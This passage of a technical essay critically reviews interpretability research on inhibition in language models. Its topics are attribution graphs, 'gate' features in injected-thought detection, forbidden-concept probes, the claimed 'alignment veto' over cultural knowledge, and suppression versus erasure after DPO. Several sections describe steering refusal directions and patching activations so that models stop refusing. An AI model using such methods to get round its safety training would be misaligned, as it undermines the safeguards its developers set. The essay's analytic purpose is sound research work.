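This share is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, and real cases often fall in between. If A and B interact, holding B fixed may give a different share from setting B to its new value, so both are worth doing.

In the version where A works through B, A raises the output by inhibiting B, which inhibits the output. Neuroscientists call this *disinhibition*. Unlike ordinary promotion, it can raise the output only until B reaches zero. If A's activity rises from 4 to 5, B falls to zero and the output reaches 4. That 4 comes from the rest of the network, and A only removes B's inhibition of it.

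In disinhibition, unit A inhibits unit B, which inhibits the output. This can make the tests from earlier sections misleading. Removing A lowers the output, so A looks like a promoter even though its direct logit attribution is zero. If A suppresses B completely, removing B changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests only prompts where the output appears will conclude that B is irrelevant. B's effect appears on prompts where A is inactive.

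### A default that known names switch off

Anthropic researchers described a chain of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which receive positive input from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. The model therefore seems to have a default tendency to decline, which features for unfamiliar names strengthen.

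When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". Features for known people and for questions with known answers had negative connections to the "can't answer" features. On this account, recognising Jordan both helps the model recall basketball and inhibits the features that would have stopped it from answering.

The researchers tested the account by changing the features' activity. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question turned off the "can't answer" features, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Disinhibition predicts this when nothing supports the right answer. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

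The researchers also tested a mistake the model had made without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, perhaps because recognising his name was enough to permit an answer. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. Both changes are what we would expect if the "known" features inhibit the other two.

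Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be quite large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Because the reported experiments changed one group of features at a time, they give good evidence that the "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, but they don't measure how much of the effect on the answer depends on that suppression. Measuring this would require strengthening the "known answer" features while holding the "can't answer" features at their original level. If the model still named a sport, the "known answer" features would have to affect the answer by another route.

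### How an attribution graph gets its minus signs

The negative connections in this account come from attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substitute these features for the MLP layers to get a replacement model. For a single prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement model's activity matches the original's exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale.

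With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how far what the source writes matches what the target reads, including anything that attention heads carry between positions. Activity is never negative in these transcoders, so an edge has the sign of its weight. For example, if a source with an activity of 3 writes (1, −2) and the target reads (1, 1), the weight is −1 and the edge is −3. If the target's other edges add up to 8, its total input is 5.

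A negative edge is a negative contribution, meaning that the source lowers the target's input in this reconstruction, for this prompt. There are several reasons to be cautious when interpreting it.

First, the replacement model may not work the same way as the original. Its correction terms guarantee that the two match on the chosen prompt, so the match isn't evidence that they share a mechanism. Without the corrections, the largest version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturbed both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in fairly similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking influences. Their estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation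 of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, so they are a good way to choose pairs for testing.

Freezing attention hides some inhibition. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend, and a graph built on fixed attention patterns has no edge for that effect. The follow-up experiments in *Circuit Tracing* keep attention fixed, so they can't reveal it either. Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. The Anthropic team studied a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to answer a harmful request before it stopped itself with "However". When they switched off features that respond to the start of a new sentence, the model mostly refused directly if attention was frozen, but kept complying if attention could change as it normally does.

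The graphs also show only active features by default, so they leave out any feature that has been completely silenced. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing questions about known and unknown people and looking at features that were active for at least one of the questions. They also suggest ablating features to see which inactive ones become active.

Combining many prompts doesn't solve this by itself. The weights between features include many interference weights, so the researchers tried adjusting each weight $V_{ij}$ by how often the two features are active together:

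$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Suppose feature $i$ completely suppresses feature $j$ whenever $i$ is active. The product $a_i a_j$ is then always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The adjustment therefore removes the weights of the most effective inhibitors along with the meaningless weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment handles inhibition badly.

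The graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers shorten them by ranking the edges and keeping the top ones. The ranking ignores signs, so a large negative edge survives. But if a feature's only inputs are +5 and −5, each counts as half of the influence on it even though they cancel. A prominent negative edge may therefore belong to a pair that has no net effect.

Experiments meant to confirm a connection can also exaggerate its strength. Ameisen and colleagues often multiplied a feature's activity by −1 instead of setting it to zero. If a source contributes −5 to a target, removing the source raises the target's input by 5, while reversing it raises the input by 10. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. Both choices make sense for checking whether a connection exists, but neither gives a fair estimate of how strongly the source inhibits the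 target in a normal run.

### Gates that favour "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces a chain from hundreds of thousands of features to a few that favour the answer "No". The researchers tested whether Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google, can tell when someone has tampered with its activity. To make a vector for "bread", for example, they took the model's activity on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 unrelated words. They added four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

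Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in about 38% of trials. It never did so in control trials numbered 1 to 10, which had no injection. The prompt includes the trial number, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples. Detection varied widely by concept, with 63 concepts never detected and 55 detected at least 90% of the time.

To find the layers involved, Macar and colleagues replaced one MLP layer's output at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then ranked transcoder features by their direct contribution to the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and took the 200 with the most negative contributions as candidate *gates*. Many of these are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets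 stronger. The top-ranked gate, feature 9959 in layer 45, fires in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

The word "ablation" has an unusual meaning in their experiments. If $F$ is a feature's current activity, $T$ the activity they want and $w_{\text{dec}}$ the direction the feature writes, they add

$$\Delta = (T-F)\,w_{\text{dec}}$$

to the MLP output. To "ablate" a feature in a run with an injection, they set $T$ to its activity without one. For a gate, this usually means turning it back up. Say a gate's activity is 5,000 normally and 2,000 after an injection. Ablating it then adds 3,000, and patching its injected value into a normal run takes 3,000 away. A reader who assumes that ablation means removal would get the gates' role backwards, because "ablating" them reduces detection.

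The table gives the share of trials in which the model reported an injected thought. The gate, "Yes", and evidence carrier experiments each used 100 randomly chosen concepts, with ten trials per concept. Evidence carriers are the features thought to suppress the gates.

| Features changed | Injection present, normal activity restored | No injection, injected activity copied in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
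| Gates, up to 200 | 10.1% | At most 25.1% |
| 200 strongest "Yes" features | No meaningful change | Near 0% |
| Evidence carriers, 441,000 | 13.8%, down from 38.6% | About 10.5% |

Turning the gates back up removes most of the reports, and turning them down without an injection produces some. Together, these results are good evidence that the gates oppose a "Yes" answer. The second effect is weaker, so lowering the gates doesn't reproduce the injection's full effect. With the gates turned back up, the model kept much of its information about the concept. When the researchers began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before.

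The "Yes" features are a useful comparison because they come from the other end of the same ranking. A large direct contribution evidently doesn't guarantee a causal effect in this experiment. One possible reason is that the ranking measures a feature's whole contribution, while the intervention only undoes the change caused by the injection. A feature that strongly favours "Yes" in both runs would rank high, and swapping it would have no effect. But Macar and colleagues say that injections activate some of these features, so this may not be the full explanation.

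What the gates inhibit is less clear, because the ranking used only the gap between "Yes" and "No". The texts that activate the top gates suggest that they promote "No" rather than lower "Yes". Another gate, feature 167 in layer 50, fires before "no" in phrases such as "to no avail" and "look no further". The distinction hardly affects the answer to a yes-or-no question, but calling these features suppressors of detection suggests that they do something more specific than promote a common word.

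The gates might also affect the model's answers to many other questions. Macar and colleagues discuss a finding by Victor Godet that injections push Mistral-22B towards "Yes" even on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. They argue that a general shift doesn't fully explain their own results, because detection doesn't depend on a single direction that favours "Yes". They took the direction that separates the average well-detected concept from the average poorly detected one. When they gave well-detected concepts a poorly detected concept's value along this direction, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they swapped everything except this direction, it fell almost as much, to 44.4%. One could test the gates directly by lowering them by the same amount while the model answers unrelated questions to which the answer is no. If the model then answered "Yes" when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3, the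 gates would hold back "Yes" in general.

In the base model, before Google trained it to act as an assistant, the top gate's activity dropped much less during injections. The method could explain part of this difference, because the researchers described both versions using features learned from the assistant version. However, replacing whole MLP layers, which requires no learned features, also showed no special role for layer 45 in the base model. The pattern remained when they removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, so the gates appear to be separate from the refusal mechanism.

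### What silences the gates

Many gates fall when the injected vector is added and also when it is subtracted. A single negative connection can't do this. If a gate's input were 5 minus the injection strength, an injection of −4 would raise it to 9. Macar and colleagues propose that other features, the *evidence carriers*, each respond to a push in one direction and lower the gate. With two carriers, a strength of $s$ gives the gate an activity of

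$$\text{ReLU}\big(5-\text{ReLU}(s)-\text{ReLU}(-s)\big)$$

At strengths of −4, 0 and 4, this equals 1, 5 and 1, which matches the inverted V they observed. The idea also fits their results for pairs of concepts that the model detects well. They injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. The model detected both directions in 23.3% of pairs, which a unit that responded to only one direction could not explain.

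The researchers chose carriers whose activity increased with injection strength and correlated both with detection and with naming the concept, and which had a negative connection to the top gates. Because the negative connection was a condition for selection, it can't count as a separate finding about the carriers. Some carriers respond to a subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections or changes of direction in informal text.

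Each carrier has very little effect on its own. Restoring all 441,000 to their normal activity cut detection by about as much as restoring at most 200 gates, and restoring only the top-ranked carriers had a modest effect. The evidence supports a claim about the carriers as a group. A carrier's negative connection to a gate doesn't by itself make that carrier an inhibitor of the gate.

For the top gate, Macar and colleagues measured the link directly on six concepts. They looked for earlier features that raised the gate's activity when restored to normal, which they called evidence carriers. They called features with the opposite effect "suppressors", although these normally amplify the gate. Restoring all the carriers raised the gate's activity from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950, slightly more than doubling it. Restoring only the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially. They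 found the same pattern for two other gates.

This is what B should do when A is removed, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose features because restoring them raised the gate, then reported that same effect. Any feature with thousands of inputs will have some that push it down, and undoing those will push it up. The comparison group doesn't solve this problem because its features had weak connections to the gate and would be expected to have little effect.

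The paper doesn't describe testing the chosen carriers on separate concepts, although it tests a different intervention, a trained vector that improves detection, on 100 concepts left out of training. The general carriers could likewise be tested on concepts that weren't used to choose them. The carriers specific to granite could be tested with the granite vector on new wordings of the question. It would also help to know the gate's activity without any injection. If restoring the carriers brings the gate back to that level, they account for its fall. If the gate goes higher, the injection must also have been pushing it up through features that weren't restored.

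The final link, from carriers through gates to the answer, rests mainly on gradients. Macar and colleagues multiply how much a feature changes with injection strength $s$ by how much the feature changes the outcome $L$:

$$\text{Steering attribution} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial s}$$

If the gate's activity falls by 300 for each unit of injection strength, and each unit of gate activity lowers the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 0.001, the product is (−0.001) × (−300) = +0.3. It is positive because the injected vector suppresses a gate that suppresses "Yes", which is disinhibition. These products are summed over the whole range of strengths, and similar ones are calculated for pairs of features. In the resulting graph for "bread", paths from the injected vector pass through carriers and converge on the top gate.

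That estimate supports the proposed route, but it is based on small changes. The joint test would restore the carriers to normal while holding the gates at the lower activity they had during the injection. Detection should stay near 39% if the carriers act only through the gates, and fall to about 14% if the gates play no part in the carriers' effect.

The existing results suggest that the carriers may not be enough to silence the gates. If they were, copying their injected activity into a normal run should produce at least as many detections as lowering the gates directly. But copying the carriers' activity gives a detection rate of 10.5%, compared with up to 25.1% for lowering the gates. Perhaps the carriers lower the gates only partway on their own. The injected vector also remains in the residual stream, where it could affect a gate without acting through any carrier.

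The model never detects "monuments", yet injecting that concept partly silences the top gate, and restoring the carriers turns the gate back up. The same happens with "trees", which the model detects 97% of the time. Macar and colleagues explain that the gate's activity falls less for concepts with low detection rates, so it may not fall far enough for the model to detect them. But the correlation between the gate's activity and detection is only −0.228, so this gate accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection. The other gates could account for more.

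The model may also fail to report an injected thought for "monuments" because the injection gives "Yes" too little support. Silencing the gates only removes inhibition, so something else must still support the answer. Setting all the gates to their levels for "trees" while injecting "monuments" would separate these explanations. If the model began to report an injected thought, the gates had been suppressing that answer, but if it still said no, something other than the gates would be responsible.

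## Claims that a model holds back an answer it has formed

The gates in Gemma3-27B affect a choice between two words. Some researchers make a larger claim, that a model can work out a whole answer and then fail to give it because something inside blocks it. They usually argue that because they can read the answer from the model's internal activity but it doesn't appear in the output, some part of the model must have stopped it.

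Finding an answer in a model's activations doesn't show that the model is holding it back, because researchers can often read information that the model was never going to output. For example, after a model reads "Name the capital of France without using the word cheese", a probe trained on its activations could detect information about cheese. But the model was never going to answer "cheese", so no part of it had to inhibit that word.

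A signal that was heading for the output can also fade without any unit pushing it down. Suppose the logit lens gives "Yes" a logit of 3 and "No" a logit of 0 at a middle layer, and no other token matters:

| What later layers do | Final logits of "Yes", "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0 | 0.95 |
| Double the length of the residual stream | 1.5, 0 | 0.82 |
| Add 5 to "No" | 3, 5 | 0.12 |
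| Take 5 from "Yes" | −2, 0 | 0.12 |

The lens would show "Yes" fading in the last three rows, but only in the last one does a unit lower its logit directly.

### Forbidden words that stay readable

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested what happens inside a model when a prompt forbids a word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with "Do not mention white bear" added, or with an instruction to include a white bear. They used probes to measure how strongly the model's activity indicated each of 17 concepts.

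Probes could easily read the forbidden concepts. At layer 4, in the positions associated with the concept, the average probe score was 0.07 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.88 when it forbade the concept and 0.87 when it asked for it. The high score for forbidden concepts is not very surprising, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". The researchers therefore tried prompts that forbade "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The concept was still readable, but recognising a polar bear from that description is part of understanding the instruction.

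The signal was weaker at the last position of the prompt, from which the reply begins. It peaked at layer 3, 0.28 above the score for prompts without the concept, and shrank in deeper layers. When the prompt asked for the concept, the signal stayed high.

The model also rarely mentioned the concept when given no instruction, doing so in only 10% of its replies. The prohibition lowered this to zero, but in about nine replies out of ten the word would probably not have appeared anyway.

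Replies to prompts that forbade a concept were slightly closer in meaning to that concept than replies to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on a similarity score. When the prompt forbade self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and leave open whether the readable information helps the model obey. It may well help, since a model can hardly avoid a topic without representing it. If removing the information made the model start using the forbidden word, that would show the information had been helping to keep the word out.

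### A signal that drops in the last layers

A variant of the injected-thought experiment is a better example of a signal that seems to be heading for the output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept's vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed an opening exchange. They removed the vector before asking whether the model detected an injected thought, so any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next.

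With no further explanation in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The logit lens showed a much larger effect inside the model. Runs with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48 of 64 and differed most around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in runs with an injection. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also showed a late drop.

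Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but don't test them. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. Such claims may be unlikely continuations of the text used in pretraining. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". Any of these could work by promoting "no" instead of opposing "yes". A change of scale leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so it can't be the whole explanation where "yes" leads at layer 60 and "no" leads at the end.

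The drop does not seem to be specific to the word "yes". The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list and measured how much information its preferences among the numbers gave about the right one. This information peaked at layers 61 and 62, then fell as well. A unit that only opposed "yes" wouldn't cause this second drop, so the last layers may be weakening several kinds of signal.

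The gates described in the previous section are a plausible cause, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't looked for them in Qwen. They propose comparing the model with its base version, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. We may not learn much from that comparison, because Macar and colleagues found that base models can't detect injections at all, so they would have no signal to suppress. A more direct test would be to measure what each unit in the last three layers adds to "yes" and "no", then remove the units that lower "yes" and see whether the answer changes.

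Whatever causes the drop doesn't block the answer under all conditions. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to only 0.8% without one. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### The alignment veto

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They argue that models encode fairly accurately what people in a country think about sensitive subjects, and that safety training adds a mechanism that keeps this information out of their replies. They call this the *alignment veto*. In a paper they revised in 2026, they put 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. They classed 29 of the questions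 as sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

When a model refused, they looked at its logits for the first token of the reply. They kept only the numbers that would have been valid answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and took the weighted average $\hat y$ as the withheld answer. If $y$ is the survey mean, the score is

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

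Suppose the numbers on a scale from 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.001 at the moment of refusal. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an average answer of 2.6. If the survey mean is 2.9, the withheld answer scores 0.90.

On the sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 on average and freely given answers scored 0.690. Withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had some training beyond the base stage and in none of the three base models, as the hypothesis predicts. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of replies classed as refusals contained an answer. When Zahraei and colleagues excluded the replies that a screen flagged as containing an answer, the gap widened slightly.

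These results show that a model's logits contain useful information about public opinion when it refuses. They are weaker evidence that it had formed an answer. In the example, the four numbers had a total probability of 1%. If the total were 90%, the rescaled probabilities and the score would be the same, so the method discards evidence about how much support the answer had. The method also produces an answer in every case. A model with no preference among the four numbers would get an average of 2.5 and a score of 0.87. To find out how much such hedging contributes to the real scores, one would have to score an even spread across the four numbers on the same questions.

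The method's main validation used cases where models answered, and the number with the highest first-token logit matched the answer 92.5% of the time. This confirms that these logits predict an answer the model is about to give, but not that they reveal one it has formed and is holding back.

### Refused and answered questions differ

The figures 0.718 and 0.690 come from different questions and countries, so they could differ without any veto. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on every question about country A and refuses 40% of them, and scores 0.6 on every question about country B and refuses 10%. With equally many questions about each country, withheld answers average 0.76 and given answers 0.68, even though refusing did not change the accuracy of any answer.

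This may be happening to some extent. Of the 16 countries, Palestine had both the most accurate answers to sensitive questions (0.731) and the highest refusal rate (35.2%). Zahraei and colleagues take this combination as a sign of the veto, but it would also inflate the score of the withheld answers. When all the data are pooled, differences between models probably have the opposite effect, because models that refuse more tend to give less accurate answers.

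Zahraei and colleagues allowed for differences between questions by comparing refusals and answers to the same question, scoring both from the logits. The withheld answers were ahead by 0.025 ($p = 0.025$). This comparison is better, but the refusals and answers to one question can still come from different countries and models. It would be better to hold the model, question and country fixed and compare wordings the model refuses with wordings it answers.

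The score also depends on how the options are labelled. In one model, reversing the labels changed a question's score by 0.147 on average and raised the overall mean by 0.070, nearly three times the 0.025 gap between refusals and answers. Relabelling might shift the scores for refusals and answers equally, which would leave the gap intact. Zahraei and colleagues recognise this sensitivity and don't rely on the score for any single question.

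The gap in the mean falls to zero ($p = 0.994$) on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, without seeing which ones led to refusals, and the 222 rated most sensitive included all 29 of the original ones. The 193 added questions must therefore average about zero or slightly below. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto affects only the narrow range of topics that safety training targets. That is possible, but the people who proposed the hypothesis chose the 29 questions, so it needs testing on new questions selected because safety training targets them.

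Another measure gave more consistent results. On both sets of questions, the full distribution of withheld answers was closer to the spread of survey responses than the distribution of given answers was. On the original 29 questions, however, this was true in only 11 of the 17 instruction-tuned models that had both kinds of reply. If each model were equally likely to go either way, 11 or more would show this pattern about one time in six.

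### What training changed

The stages of training offer another kind of evidence. These are the figures for sensitive questions in OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage:

| Stage | Questions refused | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Imitating example replies | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
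| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

In the last three rows, refusals nearly quadruple while the remaining answers become no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that training blocks the expression of the model's knowledge without damaging it. But the accuracy figures cover only the questions the model still answers. Training could have erased the knowledge needed for the questions it refuses without changing these figures.

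Before any safety training, the base model failed to answer a fifth of the sensitive questions. These failures are probably not refusals in the usual sense, because base models often continue a prompt without answering it. Still, they show that a missing answer isn't by itself a sign of a gate, which is a problem for the simplest version of the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues also look for erasure directly, using probes that predict how a country differs from the others. The probes did slightly better than guessing the average in early layers, but worse in late layers. The researchers describe the late result as an inversion of the cultural signal, which could reflect partial erasure. But a probe can also do worse than the average because it has learned accidental patterns, so the result doesn't show that the signal has reversed. The researchers conclude that blocking and partial erasure may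 coexist.

The best behavioural evidence comes from rewording questions. Models refused less when asked how an average Jordanian would respond than when asked to imagine being Jordanian. Zahraei and colleagues predicted that if the first wording lets accurate answers through, the refusals that remain should be less accurate than the answers given. This happened only for sensitive questions, which is fairly good evidence that refusals and accuracy are connected. But asking about an average Jordanian is a different task, and the model may work out its answer only when given that task, so the result doesn't show that the answer existed before the rewording.

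### Opening the gate

Zahraei and colleagues also intervened on the models. In the first intervention, they used cases where Tulu-3-8B answered a question about one country but refused the same question about another. Copying activity from the run with an answer into the run with a refusal turned the refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the other direction turned the answer into a refusal in only 7.

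The copied activity clearly affects whether the model answers, but it is less clear what that activity contains. Suppose the model answers 3 for Jordan and refuses for Egypt. Activity copied from the Jordan run could remove a block on the Egyptian answer, or it could carry over Jordan's answer of 3. One could tell these apart by choosing pairs of countries whose expected answers differ and checking which answer the model gives.

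The weak result in the other direction also counts somewhat against a gate. If the refused run contained a signal that blocks answers, copying its activity into a run with an answer should often have blocked that answer. The signal may depend on other activity that was not copied, but the same pattern would appear if the refused run simply lacked enough support for an answer. The 48 pairs cover only 8 of the 29 sensitive questions, all in one model, so they are far from 48 independent tests.

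In another experiment, the researchers weakened or strengthened internal activity along a direction associated with refusal. In a Llama model this moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, which shows that refusals are easy to change. The controls make the effect look much less specific. In Tulu, disturbing the model in random directions reduced refusals by 88% on average, compared with 100% for the chosen direction. In Llama, the chosen direction and random ones did not differ reliably. Refusal may therefore be fragile, so that many disturbances disrupt it whether or not they act on a gate.

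The paper concludes that weakening this activity lets the model output the answer it had already encoded. A refusal rate can't show this, because a model that stops refusing has to write something, and it may write a different number from the one to which it had given the highest logit.

The most specific candidate for the gate is a learned feature in layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B. It fires on 28.6% of the sensitive items, fewer than 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the benign ones. To check that the finding didn't depend on one sparse autoencoder, Zahraei and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders and removed the best-matching feature from each. The number that the logit lens predicted for sensitive questions rose by 0.29 on average, but it rose in only 16 of the 30 runs.

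Removing the feature produced a change of exactly zero in all 30 runs on benign questions. The feature never fires on those questions, so its activation is already zero and setting it to zero can't change anything. The firing pattern is evidence that the feature is selective, but the removal result, which the paper treats as evidence of selectivity, adds no further support.

The effect on sensitive questions is also hard to interpret. The researchers removed the feature and applied the lens at the same layer, so they measured the feature's direct effect before later layers had run, not whether the model refused less. A higher number isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Egyptians rated the justifiability of terrorism at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, so raising the predicted number would usually make that answer worse.

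Zahraei and colleagues say that preference training installed the feature, because its effect is as strong just after that stage as it is at the end. Showing this would require the same measurement on the checkpoint from before preference training. They also acknowledge that the feature doesn't transfer to OLMo or Llama, where the best match was close to noise and removing it had no reliable effect.

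### Suppression or erasure after fine-tuning

When further training stops a model from doing something, it may have erased the ability or left it unused in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research, reports the view that safety training often adds a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 Medium to recognise toxic text, then found the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors are closest in direction to the probe. Many of these neurons raise the logits of swear words and insults. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from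 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO had hardly changed the weights, and the toxic neurons' output vectors still pointed the same way (with a cosine above 0.99). But the neurons fired less, because many small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that trigger them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it, and they brought the toxic text back by reactivating the neurons. This is good evidence against erasure but not evidence of inhibition, because on this account toxic words become less likely when the neurons promoting them fire less, and nothing needs to oppose those words.

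That account turned out to cover only a small part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, with Lee among the authors, tested it in four models. They left the original model's weights alone and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO:

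| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the toxic neurons accounted for 0.080 of the total fall of 0.335, or 24%. In Gemma they accounted for 2.5%.

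Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the network. Neurons that write along the toxic direction became less active and so promoted toxic text less, while others that write against it became more active and so opposed it more. The researchers divided the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity into four groups, by the direction they write in and the sign of their activations before DPO. Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity by roughly as much as DPO did, as the last column shows.

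This last result is weaker than it looks. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in a way that increased it. The four groups include only the changes that reduced toxicity, so copying them alone should lower it substantially, and in two models this lowered it more than DPO did. The experiment does show that the effect is spread widely across the network, so a search for one gate or a few toxic neurons would miss most of it.

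Researchers can also separate suppression from erasure by measuring how quickly an ability returns with a little more training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies models that learned to reason through mathematics problems and then lost accuracy after later training. Models drilled repeatedly on the same solutions lost more. After one kind of later training, a drilled model's median reply was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for a model trained on the solutions only once. The researchers decided beforehand that if five training updates closed three quarters of the gap, they would count the reasoning as suppressed rather than lost.

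Training on mathematics might just reteach it, so they also tried training on how to reason. Twenty updates closed 97% to 98% of the gap. Attempts to restore the reasoning without retraining had worked much less well. One recovered 41% of the extra accuracy loss after one kind of later training and 6.5% after another.

Such a fast recovery is hard to explain if the model had lost the ability. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models whose developers had filtered dangerous biological material out of the pretraining data. Those models still resisted acquiring the related ability after 10,000 updates on such material. But a quick recovery doesn't show that anything was actively suppressing the ability that returned. The model may only have lost the habit of starting its replies with reasoning, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* drops its claim that more than a habit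 was lost.

### What would show a veto

A convincing test for a gate that blocks an answer would start with the base model. If training installed the gate over an answer the model already had, that answer should be readable in the base model on the same questions, and removing the supposed gate from the base model should have little effect. The researchers should also record the total probability of all the valid answers before rescaling them, since an answer with almost no support would be unlikely to appear even without a gate.

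The intervention then has to release the specific answer the model withheld. To test this, one could record the number favoured by the logits at each refusal, disable the supposed gate, and count how often the model gives that number. Suppose it does so on 60 out of 100 questions. This would be good evidence that the intervention released specific answers if shuffling the predictions between questions reduced the matches to 25. If the matches fell only to 55, the model probably favours the same few numbers on every question, and the result reveals very little about what it was withholding.

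The test also needs a control that applies the same procedure to random directions of the same size and counts matching answers in the same way. Both interventions may reduce refusals equally, but if the model gives the predicted answers when the gate is disabled and random answers in the control, the gate has a specific role. If the random directions produce the predicted answers just as often, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the model's refusals are easily disturbed.

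All of this could establish inhibition, but showing a veto also requires evidence that the gate keeps the answer out when its support is strong. For survey questions, researchers could add support gradually, for example by putting the survey results in the prompt, and check inside the model that support for the answer has grown. Suppose the opening words of a refusal have a logit of 5 and the answer has a logit of 3. If the answer appears as soon as its logit passes 5, it was absent before only because the refusal had a higher logit. If the model keeps refusing however strong the support becomes, that would be evidence of a veto.
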